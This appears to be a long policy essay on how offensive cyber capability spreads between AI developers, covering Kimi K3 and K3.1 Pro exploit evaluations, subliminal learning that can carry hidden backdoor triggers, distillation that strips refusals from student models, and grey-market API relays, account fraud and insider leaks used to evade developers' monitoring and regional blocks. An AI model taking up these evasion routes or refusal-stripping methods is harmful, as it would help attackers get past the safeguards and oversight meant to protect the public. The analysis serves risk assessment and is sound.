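In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reported that it scored close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks. But its hacking ability was much further behind. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model before its weights came out and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

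One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a known flaw and has to turn it into a working exploit. It gets credit for milestones ranging from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, where an attacker can run any code on the target. K3 scored 32%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 never reached arbitrary code execution, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 flaws.

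The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards for these tests, so the gap reflects a difference in ability.

If Moonshot trained K3 on Fable 5's outputs, as the White House alleges, this looks like a skill that did not transfer. K3 is strong in areas where Fable 5 answers freely, but weak in those where its filters withhold answers. The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible reason for the weakness. But it also reported that K3 was far behind in mathematics, which Fable 5's filters do not cover, so withheld answers can't explain that gap. A more general cause, such as less reinforcement learning on very hard problems, could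 explain both weaknesses. Students also tend to recover less of the teacher's ability on long tasks than on short ones, and writing an exploit is a long task.

K3 still had some hacking ability. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. For *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular ran a copy of K3 on its own machines and found it strong on self-contained tasks, including some in browser exploitation and memory corruption. K3 seems to have had much of the skill but lacked the most difficult part, which is a different pattern from that of a model that had never seen a hacking example.

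### Acquiring the skill by other training

Moonshot closed much of the gap within three months using the same base model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October, is K3 with far more reinforcement learning. The model's ability to find and exploit flaws kept rising during that training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the rise to security tasks among the many it used for reinforcement learning, and to security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between the first broad training on text and the later fine-tuning.

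Moonshot removed the security data from both stages before the open release but kept the general coding tasks. It then compared the resulting model with a version trained with the security data included. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution with the usual protections switched on.

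The version with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks. The released version solved 81%, and the original K3 had solved 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The extra training had thus been worth 57.2 points with the security data and 47.7 points without it. About five-sixths of the improvement survived the removal:

(81.0 − 33.3) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 83%

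The remaining improvement presumably came from general training in coding and long tasks, although Moonshot's selection may have missed some security material. The removal also did not affect what K3 had learned about security in its original training.

The comparison has a weakness that favours this reading. A version that solves nine tasks in ten is close to the top of the scale, where a real loss of skill can look small. On harder flaws, the removal might have lowered the score by more than 9.5 points. The test is also Moonshot's own. AISI has since tested the model on simulated networks with stronger defences than those in AISI's earlier tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, on three of these networks, the model did about as well as the one Anthropic reserves for approved users. Neither model completed the hardest network. So the released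 version has real hacking ability, however much the removal reduced it.

Moonshot removed security examples, whatever their source, from two whole stages of its own model's training, and the model could still exploit most of the flaws in its test. The experiment did not test distillation, but it is relevant to a teacher's filters, which remove security examples only from the data that an outsider collects. For a laboratory with a base model as strong as K3, the missing examples in a distilled dataset are probably a minor obstacle.

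A laboratory that wants the skill has no reason to leave such examples out. The Chinese company Z.ai trained its GLM-5.3 model specifically for security work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model became so good at finding and exploiting flaws that Z.ai held back its weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that the company had included training data and environments for security work. Hacking suits reinforcement learning because a program can score each attempt by whether the exploit works, so no teacher has to demonstrate one.

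The teacher's permitted answers can also directly help a student learn the restricted skill. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that training on a safeguarded model's harmless outputs closed about 40% of the gap in a hazardous capability.

### Subliminal learning

A teacher's outputs may also carry traits that nobody can see in them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a model to love an animal, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every response that contains anything except numbers. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining responses, without the instruction, and ask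 it for its favourite animal. In one version with wolves, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

Filtering the text for references to wolves could not have stopped this. If the ability to write exploits could pass between any two models in the same way, restricting a public model's outputs would do little against distillation. But the original effect required the teacher and student to share a base model.

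A simplified calculation shows why the condition matters. Let θ₀ be the parameters of the base model, and suppose the teacher acquired its trait through a small change Δ, so that its parameters are θ₀ + Δ. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by approximately JΔ, where J is a matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. A student that also starts at θ₀, and takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, moves in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

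Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

which is never negative. Whatever the prompts are about, training on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher's parameters or, at worst, at right angles to them, and the trait can come along. A student built on another base starts somewhere else, and its parameters play different roles. Moving it towards the teacher's outputs on number lists then gives no such guarantee.

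Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random parameters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same result for two open model families, Qwen and OLMo. Training either one on numbers generated by the other did not make it prefer cats, dogs or tigers.

More recent work has found that some transfer occurs without a shared base, but it is usually faint. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials on small models, mostly with 160 million parameters. They counted a trial as showing transfer if the student came to favour the teacher's animal more than any student in a control group did. When teacher and student shared a base, transfer occurred in 97% of trials, with a typical gain in those trials of 35.3 percentage points. When the two had started from different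 parameters and read their training data in a different order, it occurred in 19%, with a typical gain of 0.8 points. A shared base gave no consistent advantage to students that learned from the teacher's full probabilities, but a customer who sees only text can't train that way.

Even when the teacher and student share a base model, the effect can be fragile. When Nief and colleagues left out the standard opening instruction used in the student's training, the student's mentions of wolves fell to 12.9%. The effect appeared when they trained a small set of added parameters (a method called LoRA), but not when they trained the whole model. Tang and colleagues did find it when training a whole model, so it is not just a by-product of LoRA.

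Most of these experiments concern fondness for an animal, a tree or a colour. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), researchers have also transferred hidden triggers for bad behaviour and narrow abilities such as predicting the outputs of a small random network. Writing an exploit is far more complicated than any of these, and a Qwen or Kimi model that an outsider trains on Claude's text does not share Claude's base. Subliminal learning is a more serious concern inside a company. A developer that trains a public model on the outputs of a restricted model with the same base can't assume that cleaning the text removes everything it wants to withhold.

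### Losing the safeguards

Refusals seem to pass from teacher to student much less reliably than ability does. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) trained an open Llama 3 model on answers that Meditron-7B, a medical model, had given to ordinary medical questions. The total cost was about $12. The student closely reproduced Meditron's medical answers. It gave unsafe answers to 86% of requests for dangerous help, such as unsafe procedures or ways to misuse drugs, compared with 66% for Meditron and 46% for the Llama model before this training.

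Meditron was worse at refusing than the untrained Llama model, so the student had few good refusals to learn from. The study shows more clearly that the student became less likely to refuse than it was before training. All of its new examples were helpful answers to harmless questions, and these seem to have been enough to cause this. The percentages are rough because an automated system judged the answers and the hand-written test had only 50 prompts, but a rise of 40 points is hard to attribute to chance.

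Among models in actual use, the contrast is sharpest in the nonprofit SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai. SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks that could serve both research and harm. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish the test.

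Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 may be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. If they are right, the student came close to its teachers in ability but kept almost none of their refusals. The suggestion is unproven, however, and the missing refusals are poor evidence for it. GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, chooses which refusals to train into its models, and a laboratory that had never distilled another company's model could also choose to leave them out.

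CAISI (2026) called the performance of GLM-5.2's safeguards mixed. The model helped with exploit development but blocked some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than American models did. Kimi K3 also didn't refuse to attempt exploits or attacks in the British and American tests. A student with weak safeguards can therefore be more useful to an attacker than a stronger teacher behind filters.

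## How is access resold to people who were refused it?

People need access to a closed model to distil it or use it in an attack, and developers refuse some customers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and people in China, Russia and Iran cannot use OpenAI's API directly. People who are refused access can buy it on a grey market. In September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. It lists access routes that include the developers' own APIs, cloud providers, third-party aggregators, proxies called transfer stations, and premium subscriptions shared among teams of developers. According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests over several routes and switch automatically when a developer blocks one.

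### Transfer stations

A transfer station is a server outside the blocked region that forwards a customer's requests to the model through an account the station controls, then passes the responses back. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, describes a chain of small businesses behind each station. Merchants supply the accounts and ways to pay for them, the station's operator pools the accounts, and the customers are individual programmers, companies and smaller resellers. Hardly anyone runs the whole chain. When Anthropic closes an account, a merchant can supply another, and a new station can replace a closed one within hours.

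Nobody has published a reliable count of the sellers. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites one occupant of an ordinary Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants resold access. 안 (2026), in the ZDNet Korea column *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, cites The Information's estimate of thousands to tens of thousands of sellers across China. Many are very small. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, traced 17 such services and found that individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of them. Four had shut down by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

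The developer sees the station's accounts and network address, but not the customer. One account may carry requests from dozens of unrelated people. Anthropic found a single network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once that mixed distillation requests with ordinary ones. Anthropic could still identify some of the distillation by comparing accounts and finding that they shared payment methods, sent requests at coordinated times, or sent variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times.

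These signals reveal a large buyer building a dataset much better than they reveal a station's ordinary customers, who each have their own work to do. They can also fail against a large buyer. According to 안, Anthropic reported in September that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded their own customers' questions to Claude. Real questions vary far more than invented ones, so there is no repeated prompt to find. (안 discloses that he is a business partner of MiniMax, another company that Anthropic accuses.)

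### Aggregators, cloud platforms and shared accounts

Some intermediaries are legitimate. An aggregator such as OpenRouter has agreements with many developers to offer their models through one interface, and its customers are mostly programmers who don't want a separate account for each model. But the American agencies say that aggregators automatically obscure information about the user. The developer then sees only the aggregator's traffic, so the aggregator is better placed to notice a suspicious customer. The agencies want developers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare what they see, because a campaign spread across all of them may not look suspicious to any one of them.

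Cloud platforms such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) also sell access to other companies' models. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) says that some resellers sign enterprise contracts with Anthropic or AWS through shell companies they set up in the United States and parts of Asia and the Middle East. The claim is third-hand, since IANS took it from a South Korean newspaper's summary of reporting by The Information. If the claim is right, the provider sees a registered business whose volume of requests looks normal for an enterprise. The provider could better detect these resellers by checking who owns the business and whether its requests fit the work it says it does.

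A premium subscription costs a flat monthly fee, so a reseller can divide one among many customers. 华尔街见闻's *倒卖Token，隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利*, a Chinese report on the trade, describes sellers who split each account 20 ways. The developer sees one subscriber with implausibly high usage. The agencies recommend comparing usage with the type of subscription and watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage. These checks might also flag a hard-working programmer who runs several automated agents.

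People also redistribute free access. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, found 513 open-source projects that turn free chatbots or trial offers into an API for other programs, 93% of them created in 2026. Of 62 services whose terms the researchers could read, 50 restricted redistribution and 48 restricted account sharing.

Any of these sellers can get access through stolen credentials, and the final buyer may not know. The developer is more likely to detect the theft of an existing account, because it can notice a sudden change from the customer's past usage and the victim will complain about the bill. A new account opened with a stolen card has no history, so the developer may learn of the theft only when the cardholder disputes the charge. Qian could not establish how much of the market depends on stolen cards.

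### Why resold access is cheaper than the real thing

Resellers in China charge far less for Claude than Anthropic does, though one would expect higher prices there if regional blocks had made it scarce. Qian found that a dollar's worth of usage usually sold for about one yuan, and put discounts at 70–90%. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, published by the company Vectoral, cites a package worth $3,333 at Anthropic's prices that sold for 425 yuan. At about seven yuan to the dollar, that is less than 2% of Anthropic's price. The cheapest of the 49 relays Lenhard tracks had a median discount of 97.8%.

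A simple calculation shows how this can pay. Ignoring other costs, a reseller breaks even when

price per dollar of usage = cost of the account / list price of the usage it supplies before it closes

To break even at 10 cents on the dollar, a reseller has to get $2,000 worth of usage, at the API's list prices, from a $200 subscription. If the developer closes the account after only $500 worth, the break-even price rises to 40 cents. The developer can therefore hurt resellers without catching every account, provided it catches accounts early. At two cents on the dollar, the reseller would need $10,000 worth of usage from the same subscription, so resellers offering the deepest discounts probably need accounts that cost them almost nothing or some other source of income.

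One such source is cheating the customer, for example by sending a request to a cheaper model and labelling the answer as Claude's. Zhang and colleagues tested three services in detail and found that the model they sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 37% on a medical exam, against 83.82% through Google's own API. Of 24 model endpoints, 11 failed a test designed to identify a model from its answers. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 English-language relays that accepted cards or PayPal. Answers differed suspiciously from the official model's at seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few relays, the gap between the two groups could be chance (p = 0.07), and the suspicious answers could come from altered settings as well as a substituted model. Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000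 more input tokens than the official API counted for identical requests.

The advertised discounts therefore overstate how cheaply people get the real model. A laboratory that pays a dishonest relay for access to Claude Opus in order to distill it may also be training its student on the responses of a much weaker model. The American agencies say that the companies they accuse run elaborate quality checks on the responses to detect countermeasures by the developer. Such checks would presumably catch some dishonest relays too.

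An operator can also sell the conversations. Everything a customer sends and receives passes through the station, including long programming sessions in which the customer corrects the model's mistakes. In May, Qian reported that Chinese developers believed some operators were selling these logs, though nobody had verified it. According to 안, Anthropic's September report described a case in which the Chinese company SenseTime used records of users' conversations with Claude for distillation, having bought them from a data vendor that got them through a relay.

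### What the buyers want

Most buyers seem to want the models for ordinary use. Qian lists professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists among them, and the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues traced appeared in 187 academic papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Although SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* warns about distillation, it also cautions that a relay's presence doesn't prove that all its customers are distilling. The volume of relay traffic is therefore a poor measure of how much distillation occurs. But the SenseTime case suggests that even a student who only wanted help with an assignment may have contributed to a training set without knowing it.

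Some buyers are attackers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on November 24 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The agency named open models and resellers together, so its remark doesn't show how much of the rise depends on resale. It also said that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, which fits with the use of ordinary models and gives no sign that anyone was buying access to a restricted one.

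The developer's classifiers still screen requests that reach Fable 5 through a transfer station, including requests for exploits, but the buyer escapes account bans. Someone who keeps testing the filters can continue through another account, and the developer can't connect the attempts to a person. Qian adds that an attacker could divide a harmful task into innocent-looking steps and send them through different accounts, which would make it hard for the developer to piece the task together.

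### What identity, ownership and regional rules achieve

Regional blocks stop people who won't make much effort to get around them, and push the rest towards relays. The resulting bans are also hard to predict. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* describes users who lost their Claude accounts without warning despite using foreign phone numbers and payment methods.

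Anthropic tightened its ownership rule on September 5, 2025. It now refuses service to any entity that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions, wherever the entity operates. This closed an easy route for Chinese groups with foreign subsidiaries. A shell company can still conceal its owners, and a company 49% owned from China still meets the ownership rule. The rule also excludes firms in Singapore or Germany that are majority-owned by companies from unsupported regions, whatever they want the model for.

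In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government-issued photo ID and a live selfie. Resellers can respond with forgeries or pay real people, often in poorer countries, to take the check. Qian gives no price for this, but notes that iris scans taken for Worldcoin, an unrelated identity scheme, sold for under $30. If a Claude check cost resellers about the same, opening accounts for the $5 credit that Anthropic gives new users would be pointless. The break-even price for the $200 subscription in the calculation above would rise only from 10 cents to 11.5 cents.

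Resellers were still offering discounts of around 90% in May and June, after these checks began. This is only limited evidence that the checks are ineffective, because Anthropic applies the identity check selectively and the discounts partly reflect substituted models. The checks also force anyone who wants millions of exchanges to use many accounts, and Anthropic looks for coordination among accounts. A laboratory that could open one large account under a false name would be harder to detect.

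The harm to honest users is harder to measure. They must hand over an identity document and an image of their face, and those without suitable documents may lose access. Anthropic has also tightened verification for students, startups and security researchers, because people had exploited those sign-up routes most often. A scientist in a blocked country must either go without or use a relay that may supply the wrong model. Zhang and colleagues decline to treat using a relay as misconduct in itself, but the published results may then describe a model that the scientist never tested. People who sell images of their faces to resellers also take a risk, since criminals can reuse the images to open fraudulent bank accounts in their names.

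### Could resale reach a restricted tier?

Transfer stations survive on public services because they can replace accounts faster than the developer closes them, and no employee will ever look at most of the millions of accounts. This approach would not work against Project Glasswing, which had roughly 200 member organisations by June, all known to Anthropic by name. A developer with so few customers can learn what each one normally does and call when something changes. A reseller would have to get another organisation approved to replace each banned one, so nobody could run a pool of 20,000 accounts.

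Resellers can't reach the highest tiers through free credits or split consumer subscriptions, because developers don't sell those tiers that way. An aggregator would itself need approval, and OpenAI forbids approved customers from reselling access. A shell company could apply, but it would have to pass as a security firm with staff, clients and a reason to need the model. For Anthropic's Specialized Access, it would also face a review involving the US government.

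The lowest tiers are more exposed because an individual can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access with a photo ID, and the grey market already supplies identities for ordinary accounts. In February, Anthropic listed security research programmes among the most exploited sign-up routes. This shows that fraudsters had already learned to pose as security researchers, but it isn't evidence that anyone has bought their way into a restricted tier, because those programmes predate Glasswing and the current tiers.

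People who were refused access could reach even the highest tier by using stolen credentials or buying access from an approved customer's employee, because both methods rely on an approval that someone else obtained. 华尔街见闻 reports that staff at some large companies sell access to ordinary models by connecting a private relay to the company's cheap or unlimited account. In either case, the developer sees activity from an approved customer's account. A sudden jump in volume would stand out, but a few requests for exploits might look like the customer's normal work.

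None of these sources documents the resale of a restricted tier. Qian, Lenhard, and Wu and colleagues describe a trade in public models, and the models that the American agencies list for DeepSeek and Moonshot are also all public. The group that used Mythos Preview without approval got access through an Anthropic vendor. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that no such resale happens, since a seller with one very valuable account would have good reason to deal privately. An open advertisement for Mythos wouldn't prove much either, because many relays appear to sell one model under another's name.

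## How does access leak from approved organisations?

Someone who works for an approved organisation, or for one of the developer's contractors, can get access without buying it or faking an identity. The clearest reported case involves Mythos Preview. On April 21, 2026, two weeks after Anthropic announced the model, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day of the announcement. They relied partly on access that one person had through work for an Anthropic contractor, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*.

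### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Bloomberg's account rests mainly on one unnamed person, apparently the same contractor. The person supported it with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to the passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026). That is good evidence that the group could use the model. The other details depend on the person's word, including the claims that the group had access to other unreleased Anthropic models and had sent Mythos no cybersecurity prompts. The person said the group wanted to play with new models and kept to tasks such as building simple websites so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. Someone who fears reprisal has a reason to describe the use as harmless. But none of the reports describes an attack by the group or gives the number of requests it sent.

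Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems, but did not say whether the access had occurred. In its statement of April 22, quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*, it added that it had found no evidence of activity beyond its vendors or any effect on its own systems.

Much of the other coverage repeated Bloomberg and so adds no independent confirmation. Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), for example, credits Bloomberg for its account. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also quotes David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, who speculated that if a random forum had got in, China already had too. The forum group had a member with a contractor's permission, so its success is weak evidence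 of how easily an outsider without one could get in. An intelligence service could try to recruit someone with that permission, but nobody has produced evidence that one did.

Jake Williams, a security expert quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), criticised Anthropic for not detecting the unauthorised use on its own. He inferred from this that Anthropic had limited the release more for lack of computing capacity than for security. The criticism seems fair if the group really had access for two weeks. His inference about motive is weaker, because a company can believe a model is dangerous and still guard it badly.

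### Employees, contractors and customers

An employee of an approved organisation can misuse their legitimate access. A security tester might use the model against a former employer, or a programmer might rent out their account through a private relay. Such misuse is detectable only from the content, timing or volume of the requests.

A contractor with weak security can unintentionally give unauthorised people access to a model. Developers hire outside firms to evaluate their models, and these firms may get access before customers do. The developer can vet the firm but usually depends on it to supervise its staff and to withdraw access when someone's work ends.

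Customers who mean no harm can also give more of their staff access than their agreement allows. Anthropic's higher tiers limit how many people in each organisation may use the model. A team with too few places might share a login, or connect the model to an internal tool that the whole company can use. The developer then no longer knows how many people can use the model, and will find it harder to trace a later leak to one of them.

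An approved organisation could also collect the model's outputs to train its own model. Just Security lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA among Glasswing's founding partners, all of which also develop AI models. There is no evidence that any of them has trained on Mythos outputs. If one did, the developer would struggle to notice, because a company scanning large amounts of its own code has good reason to send many requests and keep the answers.

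### How the risk grows with the number of organisations

Even if each approved organisation is unlikely to leak access, a leak somewhere can be likely. If each of n organisations has the same yearly chance p of a leak, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 2%, this comes to about 64% for 50 organisations (roughly the number in Glasswing at its launch), 87% for 100, and 98% for 200 (roughly the number after the June expansion).

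| Organisations | 0.5% yearly chance each | 2% each | 5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22% | 64% | 92% |
| 100 | 39% | 87% | 99% |
| 200 | 63% | 98% | over 99.9% |

To keep the yearly chance of any leak below 10% with 200 organisations, each would need a leak rate of no more than about 0.05% a year, or one leak in 1,900 years. The risk also depends on how long access lasts, so 200 organisations with access for six months carry the same risk as 100 with access for a year.

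The 2% rate is an assumption, since nobody has published a measured one. Using the same rate for every organisation also assumes that a small software foundation and a multinational company are equally risky. Lindner estimated that thousands of people at the original companies probably had access to Mythos. If 3,000 people each had a one in 2,000 chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 78%, regardless of how many organisations employed them. A calculation based on Glasswing's membership would also have left out vendors such as the company working for Anthropic through which the reported Mythos access came.

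It is also unrealistic to assume that leaks are independent, because many organisations use the same cloud services, login systems and contractors. A flaw in one of these could expose several organisations at once. For a given average leak rate, these shared dependencies make both a year without leaks and a year with many leaks more likely. In the extreme case where all 50 organisations leak together or not at all, the chance of at least one leak in a year is only 2%.

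Uncertainty about the rate has a similar effect. Suppose security practices are equally likely to be good everywhere, with a leak rate of 0.5%, or poor everywhere, with a rate of 3.5%. The average is still 2%, but the chance of at least one leak among 50 organisations falls from 64% to 53%. The calculation supports the point that risk rises quickly with the number of organisations, but the exact percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts.

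It also counts every leak as equal, whether someone used the model for an afternoon or copied its responses for a year.

### What an intruder can take

A brief intrusion can be enough for an attack. At the success rate Mythos Preview showed in Anthropic's Firefox test, an intruder would need only a few attempts at each flaw.

Copying the model broadly takes many more exchanges. Suppose five people had each sent Mythos Preview 100 requests a day for the two weeks before Bloomberg's report. They would have collected 7,000 exchanges, less than 1% of the 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used to distil R1. Collecting 800,000 in two weeks would have taken about 40 requests a minute, day and night. People typing into a chat window couldn't do that, but a program could if the account's limits allowed it.

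Copying a narrower set of skills takes less data. Muennighoff and colleagues used only 1,000 examples for mathematics, so 7,000 well-chosen exchanges might teach a strong base model something useful. Simple websites would be a poor choice of example, because they show little that Mythos can do and public models can't. Copying the model's hacking skill would require records of successful attacks, which are long, and some attempts fail. Kopiczko and colleagues used 4,000 teacher runs in their software-repair experiment, and their student fell far short of the teacher. Spread over two weeks, that many runs would come to about 12 an hour, which might not stand out at a contractor that evaluates models.

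Closing a compromised account quickly does more to prevent copying than to prevent attacks. If the developer notices the intruder after a day, the intruder probably has too little data to train a good student model but may already have a working exploit.

### Insider theft at AI companies

The best-documented insider theft at an AI company was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* reports trial evidence that Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train and run large models. During the same period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told potential investors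 that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

Google did not lock Ding out of its network until about 18 months after his first upload. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, on the original charges, says that he allegedly evaded Google's systems for detecting the removal of data. According to Bloomberg's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), Google locked him out in late 2023, after learning that he had presented his start-up to potential investors in China. Prosecutors also said that he had asked a former intern to swipe his badge at Google's offices while he was in China. The entry log would then have recorded him as being in the office.

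A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires intent to benefit a foreign government or knowledge that the theft would do so. In August the judge overturned the espionage counts, finding too little evidence of such intent or knowledge (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. The State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company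 sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

Ding seems to have acted to advance his own career and business. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had passed the files to anyone, according to The Wire China. In an earlier case, Anthony Levandowski, who also went on to work elsewhere in the industry, pleaded guilty to one count of stealing trade secrets from Google's self-driving car programme, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. The forum group reportedly acted out of curiosity. A background check that looked for ties to foreign governments would probably have missed all of these people.

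Two more recent cases are still accusations. Prosecutors accuse a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. They argued for his detention by citing his "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. Apple has sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that OpenAI used recruitment as a form of espionage, according to Forlini (2026), in *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage*.

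Ding pitched his company to investors in public, and the contractor in the Mythos case spoke to a reporter. An insider who did neither might have gone unnoticed, so the known cases don't show how common such leaks are. Ding's case also differs from the misuse of a restricted model because he took documents that he could still read after he lost access to Google's network. Someone who misuses a model has to keep sending requests through the developer's systems, which gives the developer more chances to notice.

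### Logs, retention and contracts

Logs help most when each person has a separate login and the developer knows what work that person is supposed to do. The terms for Mythos Preview allowed only cybersecurity work, so a customer's request for a simple website should have looked odd. From a contractor that evaluates models, the same request could be an ordinary test. Monitoring only for attempted attacks would have missed the group's reported use in either case.

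Customers have good reason not to want their exchanges stored. A security team's prompts may describe unfixed flaws, and a thief who obtained them would learn where to attack. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system Anthropic introduced in September 2026. It combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention, which means the developer does not keep customers' prompts and responses. The monitoring therefore has to detect misuse as it happens. If the developer learns of a leak two weeks later, it can't check whether the intruder was building websites or writing exploits. Keeping only the time and size of each request would reveal an unusually large collection of outputs, but probably not an individual attack.

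The developer can also require customers to delete outputs after a fixed period, but it can't easily check that they do, and an organisation that wants training data can copy the outputs first. Honest customers may also have good reason to keep outputs, since the maintainer of a program can't fix a flaw without a report that explains it. Products that return only a finished patch or alert avoid part of this problem.

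Contracts can forbid resale, sharing and training on outputs, and can require customers to report a breach quickly or submit to an audit. These terms should work best at deterring a large company from deliberately breaking them, because it has money and a reputation to lose. They do less to deter individuals. The forum group had not signed a Glasswing customer agreement, and Ding's alleged conduct breached his employment agreement and a code of conduct he had signed.

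Legal action is also slow compared with how long a restriction is meant to last. Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024, and the judge sentenced him 30 months later, whereas Anthropic expected other companies to match Mythos within a year. A court case might deter the next insider, but it would probably end after the capability had spread.

A wide release can also weaken the legal case. Information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to protect it. Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not done this, since more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files. The jury convicted him anyway, but a developer that gives hundreds of organisations access to the same model may make that argument easier for a future defendant.

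## How much did distillation help Chinese developers catch up?

Few leaks from restricted tiers have come to light. American officials complain most about the copying of public models, and during 2026 Anthropic and the US government accused eight Chinese companies of it. Keeping model outputs from those companies should slow the spread of a capability if they caught up mainly by distilling American models, but it would gain little time if they would have caught up anyway through their own engineering.

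### The allegations

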